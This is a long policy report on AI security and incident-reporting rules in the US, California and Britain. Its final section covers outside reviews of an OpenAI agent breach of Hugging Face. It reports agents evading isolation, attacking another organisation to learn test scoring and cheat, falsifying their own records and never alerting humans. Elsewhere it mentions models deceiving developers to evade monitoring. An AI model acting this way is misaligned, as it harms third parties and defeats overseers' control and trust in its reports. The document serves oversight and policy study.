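| Set up a White House council to assess emerging threats quickly | IAPS | None | Absent |

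The plan called for protecting private developers' work, but IAPS still wanted robust measures to achieve this, such as specialised break-in tests and a federal programme for sharing threat information. The plan's goal for new military and intelligence data centres was closer to SL5. They were meant to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted by IAPS), roughly the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. But the newest weights are on developers' own servers, which a secure military site does not protect. IAPS wanted the administration to make contractors train and fine-tune military AI systems inside the new centres, which would have protected at least some of the weights.

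The federation's early-warning proposal would have had developers tell the government what their models could do. The plan's AI-ISAC would instead warn organisations such as banks and hospitals about threats. The federation also wanted a hub to collect incident reports, while the White House concentrated on how to respond to incidents. In both cases the plan left out developers' reports about their own models. One IAPS researcher similarly complained that the plan was much stronger on watching foreign developers than on transparency from American ones.

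The proposal to support the AI Safety Institute was the closest match. The Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few weeks earlier, when its survival was in doubt. IAPS counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan but noted that no law guaranteed its existence and that it would need more resources. The three executive orders issued by the time of the IAPS review dealt only with promoting AI. Jenny Marron, IAPS's director of policy, asked whether there would also be orders for the security measures.

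### What agencies had done by late 2026

The clearest progress was on incident response. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary incident response practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. NIST called the practices progress on the 2025 plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

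The agencies defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, and they defined near misses separately. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent tricked by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count as a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. The agencies advised developers to give agents as little access as possible, be able to shut them down quickly, and expect them to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They also advised developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and to notify the government. The federation's reporting idea partly returned in this last recommendation, but only as advice and without a hub.

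The plan may not have been the main reason for these practices. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That gave officials a more urgent reason to write guidance than a year-old recommendation.

Progress on secure data centres is harder to see. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was still urging defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. This suggests that the standards were not yet settled.

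CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money.

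The federation had asked for a strong testing institute, and the White House adopted the recommendation in its plan. The recommendation then stalled before implementation because the plan could not guarantee the staff, money and permission to publish that an agency needs.

### The order that Trump postponed

The security order that Marron had asked about came in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. A law firm wrote in Mondaq that Mythos and a similar OpenAI system effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

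In late May the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", a hostile name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

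On 2 June he signed a similar order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The head of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The public release could come later. The developer and the government would choose the partners together.

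The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR found one other notable change, which gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultation.

Trump also specified that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit. Agencies therefore can't use the section to create anything like the licensing regulator that Gladstone proposed in 2024. But Congress could still create one, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws.

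Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought its rules were voluntary in name only and would give officials more ways to control AI.

### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes how the government and companies would use AI to find and check flaws in critical infrastructure and coordinate repairs. GOLD EAGLE overlaps with the AI-ISAC in the 2025 plan, since both are meant to warn operators of critical infrastructure. But it deals with software flaws rather than AI threats in general, and companies do not have to report to it.

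In August an official confirmed that the framework for frontier models was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intends to keep it secret. Her account suggests that officials had already been pressuring developers without published rules. In the two months after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access, with no public criteria for choosing them.

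Participation may therefore be less voluntary than it seems. In its Mondaq analysis, the law firm expected developers to feel some pressure to take part, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. A developer that had seen Anthropic's models shut down would have an even stronger reason to cooperate.

De Mooy accepted that the government may review such models before release and keep its tests secret. She wanted it to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, and a rule that the developer may release the model when the time runs out. She also wanted developers to receive written reasons for any restriction and be able to appeal. The public, she argued, should at least learn how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

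Developers could tell in advance whether Biden's reporting duty applied, because they can estimate how much computing power a training run will use. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a final stage of training that uses little of it can make a model much more capable. Trump's order relies on a test of what the model can do, which is a better guide, but the test is classified, so it is harder for developers to predict whether a model will be covered. De Mooy suggested using a public threshold to decide which models to examine and then testing those models for dangerous capabilities, which would make the process predictable without publishing the tests.

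### Mythos, the companies and the advisers

The White House probably issued the order because of Mythos. It had published security recommendations in July 2025 but issued no comparable order for more than ten months, until the government had to deal with a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. The order's scope also fits this explanation, because its frontier-model test covers only cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists had wanted early warning about biological and chemical weapons and self-replicating AI as well, though the White House may have left these out to keep the order narrow.

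The companies' influence is clearest in the shorter access period. Trump cancelled the signing after their overnight campaign, and the version he later signed gave the government 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some had asked for 14. The campaign can't explain the wording against licensing, which was already in the May draft.

Outside advisers may have influenced the order's design. The federation proposed in 2025 that developers confidentially tell the government about dangerous capabilities and that agencies bring in outside partners to prepare defences. The order's arrangement for early access is similar, and officials who had read the proposal could have used it as a template when Mythos appeared. But they could also have copied Anthropic, which had already given Mythos to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first.

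Sacks's remark suggests he thought people worried about AI catastrophe had inspired the draft. The remark is poor evidence that they had, because linking the draft to "doomers" was a way to turn the president against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the signed order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. That framing is closer to the Institute for Security and Technology's argument about foreign threats than to warnings about extinction.

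### IFP's 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. IFP responded in August with an assessment of their argument and 23 recommendations.

IFP found some evidence that companies were getting close to full automation, but less evidence that automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP considered the risks plausible but hard to measure. These risks included dangerous capabilities arriving too fast for anyone to prepare defences, developers losing control of their models, and one company gaining too much power.

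IFP turned the vague idea of pacing into an if-then rule, like the commitments METR had recommended to developers. Experts would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Even under this rule, AI progress might be much faster than today.

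The recommendations were meant to prepare for that decision. Policy advisers often call such measures "low-regret", because they are worth taking even if the danger never arrives. IFP used five criteria to choose them. A measure had to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It had to be cheap, or useful for other reasons, if automated research never became dangerous. It also could not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody was likely to misuse.

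A bigger budget for CAISI fits these criteria well. IFP asked for at least $84 million a year, more than eight times CAISI's budget, because the government needs people who can test AI models whether or not research becomes fully automated. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had suggested $50–100 million, and OpenAI had also urged more support. Agreement between advisers and a leading developer had not been enough to secure the money by November, when CAISI still had only $10 million.

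IFP also wanted CAISI to advise a senior White House or cabinet official directly while keeping its autonomy. The informal reporting that began in the autumn brought CAISI closer to the White House, but critics feared CAISI would lose its independence as a result. Another recommendation was to make the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's lead on frontier AI, but Trump's June order had just given the most important decision to the NSA.

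Tighter export controls are harder to count as a measure with little downside. They cost the sellers of chips and chipmaking machines money even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They may also make China less willing to cooperate, although IFP wants the two governments to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress. IFP reasonably argues that a longer American lead would give the United States more time and leverage, but the controls are a bet on how China would react.

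IFP asked companies to publish data on how much research their models do, but did not want a law to require this. It wanted legal requirements only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. It left the hardest question, where to set the thresholds, to guidelines that CAISI would write with developers and outside experts. CAISI has no permanent head, and IFP considers its budget far too small.

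### New openings after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which gave the advisers a new audience. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones, though her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes. IFP had recommended similar measures, but Trahan's original bill came out a month before IFP's report, and IFP had cited the bill as an example of what Congress should do. IFP may have strengthened a case that Trahan was already making.

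On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. IFP had called for closing gaps in the chip controls, but a spying scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had put much more pressure on the department. House members also formed an AI safety caucus that will bring in contacts from industry and the intelligence agencies to assess serious incidents. The caucus would do some of the work IAPS had proposed for its White House council, but without executive branch authority.

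After six companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", named using his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027. It is supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

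## Expert advice on incident reporting in California and the United Kingdom

The White House's 2025 plan did not include the hub for AI incident reports that the Federation of American Scientists had proposed. Two months later, California enacted a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state. Britain had received similar advice in June 2024, before California's expert panel existed, but in early December 2026 it still did not require developers to report such incidents.

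### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share safety warnings between airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report near misses, including ones they caused. NASA runs the system because pilots would hesitate to confess to the aviation regulator, which can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Under separate rules, airlines must report accidents,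 and independent investigators publish their findings.

Medicine has similar schemes. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report side effects that drug trials had missed.

The same reasoning supports AI incident reporting. Developers can't test for every situation before release, and a fault in one company's model may also exist in a competitor's. But there are only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. There may also be too few reports for useful statistics, although an agency could investigate each one.

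Anyone designing a scheme has to decide who must report. A developer knows its model and can read its logs, while the victim of an attack may not know that AI was involved. The designer must also define an incident. If the definition requires actual harm, companies can easily tell when it applies, but the report comes too late to prevent that harm. Including near misses gives earlier warning but makes it harder to agree on what counts. A short deadline helps emergency services and other potential victims but gives the company less time to find the cause, so some schemes use a brief notice followed by a full report. Confidentiality makes companies more candid, but other developers learn nothing unless somebody shares the lessons.

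### A veto and a panel

California's legislature first voted to require incident reporting in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have given developers of the largest models 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. It would also have required safety plans, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

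Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and computing power, although smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting. The reporting duty was not his main complaint, but a governor has to sign or veto this kind of bill as a whole.

That month Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the panel was unlikely to recommend the same bill. Any part of the bill that the panel did support would be harder to dismiss as just what the bill's campaigners wanted.

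The panel published a draft on 18 March 2025, named 24 reviewers and invited comments through a form. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had warned of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist sceptical of such warnings. The panel's final report of 17 June has a chapter on the feedback and the changes it led to. Gladstone's workshops may have produced equally good objections, but outsiders cannot see how Gladstone responded to them.

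Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote up the panel's work as eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They argued that policymakers should not wait for harm before acting, and should also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. Because the science of testing AI was immature, they favoured policies that would generate evidence, as incident reporting does. They pointed out that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious failure, so governments need to know what happens after release. They added that existing regulators might have the power to act on some reports.

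Bommasani and colleagues stated that they did not argue for or against any particular bill, and their principle on incident reporting specifies neither an agency nor a deadline. The advice was incomplete by the standard of the Northmere example, but the panel could leave out these details because California had a legislator ready to supply them.

### From principles to SB 53

Early in 2025, Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the panel's final report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

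| Subject | The panel's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Require developers to publish more about their data, safety practices, testing and effects on society | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, but need not say how it obtained its training data |
| Incident reporting | Set up a system to monitor harm after release, and use existing regulators' powers where possible | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
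| Whistleblowers | Give them clear protection | Protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Third-party assessment | Check safety claims independently, and give outside evaluators legal protection | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. They need not use any, and evaluators get no new protection |
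| Thresholds | Fit them to the purpose of the policy, and revise them | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" developers also have yearly revenue above $500 million. A state department reviews the definitions every year |

The law's opening findings name the panel and repeat several of its principles in nearly the same words, and the governor's office said on signing that the law built on the panel's recommendations. Few cases of AI policy advice have better evidence of uptake. But the reporting duty was already in SB 1047, so this evidence doesn't show that California has it because of the panel. The panel gave the governor, who had rejected that bill, a respectable reason to accept a different version.

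The final version of SB 53 was weaker. Legislators extended the time limit for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days, narrowed the definition of an incident, and removed the audits. Wiener's July draft had still included yearly audits from 2030.

### What a Californian developer has to report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer can amend its report if it learns more.

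The report can be short, but it needs the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item is valuable because developers use their newest models before anyone outside does. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

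SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights, with death or injury as a result. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a developer losing control of a model that then causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

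The theft at Northmere, the invented company in the first section, would therefore not be reportable at first, because nobody would have been hurt. By then a criminal group would have the weights, and a foreign state might already be buying them. Requiring a report only after an injury misses the period when a warning could do the most good. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

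Only the fourth part of the definition covers anything like aviation's near misses. The agent breaches of summer 2026 injured nobody, so the companies would have had to report them only if a model had deceived its own developer in a way that revealed enough extra risk. The company makes that judgement first. It can voluntarily report less serious events, and the law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier. Aviation provides a much stronger incentive, because a pilot who reports promptly can escape a penalty, while a developer gets confidentiality but no general immunity.

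The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Every year, the office must publish a summary with the companies' names removed. If only one or two companies file reports, the office may have to leave out most of what would be useful to other companies.

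California had published no count of incidents by December 2026. Its entry in the official list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date of the first summary and shows none filed. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Even a count of zero could mean either that nothing serious had happened or that the definition was too narrow to cover the serious incidents that had occurred.

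The statute also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and if it then breaks that version, it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it. The incident practices that NIST and other federal agencies published in October 2026 advise developers to notify the government, but they could become binding in this way only if they met the equivalence test.

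Large developers that fail to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the embarrassment of getting caught is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Two other bills, introduced in 2025, dealt with third-party assessment, the largest omission from SB 53. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their conduct. In their original versions, both bills were meant to make assessors more trustworthy or more attractive to hire, but neither would have restored SB 1047's compulsory audits, so a developer could still have refused to hire an assessor.

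### British advice without a client

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, published its own report on AI incident reporting in late June 2024, about a week before a general election. British regulators already collected incident reports in their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, receives reports of faulty medical devices. But a failure of a general-purpose model might fall outside every regulator's field, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, lacked complete information about AI incidents.

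The Centre recommended that the government report incidents in its own use of AI in public services and ask regulators and experts to find the most worrying gaps in existing reporting. It also recommended that the department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database.

These were modest requests to a named department, and ministers could have started on all of them without a new law. The Centre published its report for whoever won the election, which gave it a chance to influence a new government's plans but also meant that no minister had requested the report or promised to respond to it.

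Labour won the election and said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The Centre's next report, on AI emergencies, made proposals for the expected bill. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre wanted companies to report serious incidents to the government, which would also gain emergency powers to demand information, direct companies' actions and restrict access to a model in a crisis. The Centre had earlier proposed a database that officials could build themselves, but only Parliament could create a legal duty to report, and the bill has not appeared.

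Britain's Alan Turing Institute asked for more in a September 2026 report, which called for binding rules, common safety standards and international testing. According to Qazinform, the report also called for research into how to verify entire AI systems, including the models and the people and organisations around them. It argued that "monitorability must be deliberately engineered into or alongside future models". Incident reporting depends on this, because a company can't report behaviour it can't see.

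### The October announcement

On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced measures against AI threats in a speech at Imperial College London. An OpenAI agent had recently breached an Australian government system. The agent was not known to have accessed any personal medical records, but Narayan said the incident concerned him and that a breach of Britain's own defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", Eastern Eye reported.

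In the announcement, the government made firmer commitments about its own use of AI than about developers. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that the government would extend two pilots that had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems. Ministers also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would work out the details later with Parliament, technical experts and operators.

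More than two years after the Centre's first report, the government had reached roughly the Centre's second step, which was to identify the gaps.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had criticised the announcement's vague verbs, also warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

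### A cyber bill for an AI problem

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill fits her prediction well. It updates the security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A minister defended this limited scope in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, saying the government had chosen to focus on services whose failure could pose an imminent threat to life.

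The table compares the reporting duties in the bill with those in SB 53.

| Choice | California's SB 53 | Britain's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Operators of essential services, data centres, managed IT providers and some digital services |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death or injury | Significant cyber incidents, including some that disrupt nothing |
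| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 |
| Who receives it | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in urgent cases | The relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Who else finds out | The legislature and governor, from a yearly anonymised summary | Customers whom an incident at a data centre, managed IT provider or digital service has probably harmed |

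Britain's reporting duties have shorter deadlines and cover less serious events than California's. They also give customers a chance to protect themselves, but a genuine notice asking people to change their passwords looks much like a fraudulent one. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine, although the survey came from a company that sells email services.

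But the British duties concern attacks on computer systems, whatever caused them. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it within 24 hours. The agent's developer would not have to, unless it also ran a service that the bill covers. The hospital could describe the damage but probably couldn't explain why the agent had acted as it did. In California, by contrast, the developer would have to report the incident, but only if it met the narrow definition.

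A week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow, so Parliament is approving a power before ministers decide how to use it.

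Commentators disagree about how far this power reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the power would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier. She complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving little time for scrutiny.

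In *Cyber security*, Miller thought the clause did too little. He described it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules, but he gave a useful example. One of the company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and the defences stopped it. He thought such a near miss would be reported "voluntarily, if at all", because no incident followed.

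Both accounts may be accurate. The clause could let ministers demand a great deal from a developer after an incident, but give the developer no standing duty to report it. Ministers would then need another way to learn of the incident before they could ask about it.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came between those dates and exposed another gap, because the bill did not cover government services in general. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised an amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether it should. In 2024, the Centre had wanted the government to start by reporting AI incidents in its own services. The Centre meant incidents involving AI that public bodies use, not attacks on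 those bodies, but in both cases ministers left their own departments until later.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, did accept that developers should report incidents. He proposed "guardrails" for an international agreement, including that developers be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His government was asking other countries to support incident reporting before requiring it at home. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes a technology executive, Stuart Harvey, who thought Britain should go further and make transparency a condition of operating there.

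### Why California acted first

California's two bills make a better comparison than California and Britain, because Wiener wrote both and Newsom decided on both. Both had majorities in the legislature, but only SB 53 had an expert panel behind it, and only SB 53 became law. This suggests that the panel helped. But SB 53 was also a weaker bill, mainly about disclosure, whereas SB 1047 included audits and shutdown requirements, and Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any expert advice.

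The veto probably mattered too. Newsom had said he wanted a better approach to AI safety, and it would have been awkward for him to reject a second bill that followed the advice of people he had chosen himself. In Britain, no minister had publicly turned down a reporting duty and then had to explain what should replace it. The effects of the veto and the panel can't be separated, however, because the veto led directly to the panel.

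The form of the advice depended a good deal on whether a bill was already pending. The California panel could leave out agencies and deadlines because Wiener's staff could supply them within weeks. The Centre addressed its advice on emergencies to a British AI bill that never came. When ministers wanted to act, they used a bill already before Parliament. It regulated essential services, so most of the new duties fell on those services. A dedicated AI bill would have made it much easier to put the duty on developers.

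But officials could have started a pilot database without a bill, so the lack of one doesn't explain what happened to the Centre's 2024 report. A likelier explanation is that nobody in government had commissioned the advice. Keir Starmer endorsed Matt Clifford's plan for AI, which his government had commissioned, but he didn't have to reply publicly to the Centre.

The industry's position also changed in California. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, though some trade associations still objected. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue and to be truthful about it. That made the law easy for them to accept, and may also explain why it changed less than SB 1047 would have.

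Britain has less bargaining power than California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters or major offices. They could delay a release in Britain without losing much. Smith cites GovAI's finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures don't show that regulation caused every delay, and a duty to send the government a short report after an accident would be a weak reason to withhold a product. But ministers who want companies to keep giving the AI Security Institute early access to their models have a motive to avoid a dispute.

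Events explain the timing in Britain much better than in California. Newsom signed SB 53 months before the agent breaches of 2026, so California did not need a disaster to act. Miller writes that many people in Britain see the breach of Hugging Face as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the cyber bill. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough's view that it took the attack on the pensions department and the AI Security Institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about the subject. The letter was also expert advice, but it came from inside the state and within days of the attack, while the Centre's report had been available for more than two years.

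The cyberattack that Britain had just suffered drew ministers' attention. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. Victims can report what an attack did, but they often can't tell which model was involved or whether its developer had already seen it misbehave.

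## Outside reviews of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that CrowdStrike, a security company, was checking OpenAI's understanding of the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, would examine how the agents had behaved.

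OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR and Redwood published theirs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the reviewers' findings, their methods, and their answers to a list of agreed questions. It does not include a set of recommendations, because OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident were outside the reviewers' remit. Any influence they had on those plans came through their findings and the drafts they sent to OpenAI from 1 August.

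### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already called on AI companies on 28 July to log incidents of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to know what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, METR wanted independent researchers to carry out the investigations, or at least review them.

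OpenAI agreed to a review the next day. The two sides had probably been talking before METR published its advice, so the post is unlikely to have persuaded the company. But METR's advice shaped the terms, since six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble ones it had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the review and restricted the dates it covered.

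Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they worked there for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The return visits mattered because the first records were incomplete. After their first visit, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the data the reviewers already had, because assembling the rest would take much longer.

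The reviewers then randomly sampled 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen were about the attack, and the reviewers could find the senders of only three of those in their transcripts. They warned in their draft of 7 August that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and collected nearly 1,200 transcripts for a third visit. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers could identify the senders of 99.

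The reviewers concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly generous, since one miss in a hundred is statistically compatible with a true figure of about 94.5%, but it was a great improvement on three out of fifteen. This is also the clearest case of OpenAI acting on something the reviewers wrote. They described a weakness in the evidence, and the company fixed most of it before publication.

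OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, but it agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general terms of their work. The reviewers state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

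### What the reviewers found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the reviewers found no case of an agent alerting a human. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their own records, which the reviewers found in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, easily spotted experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones.

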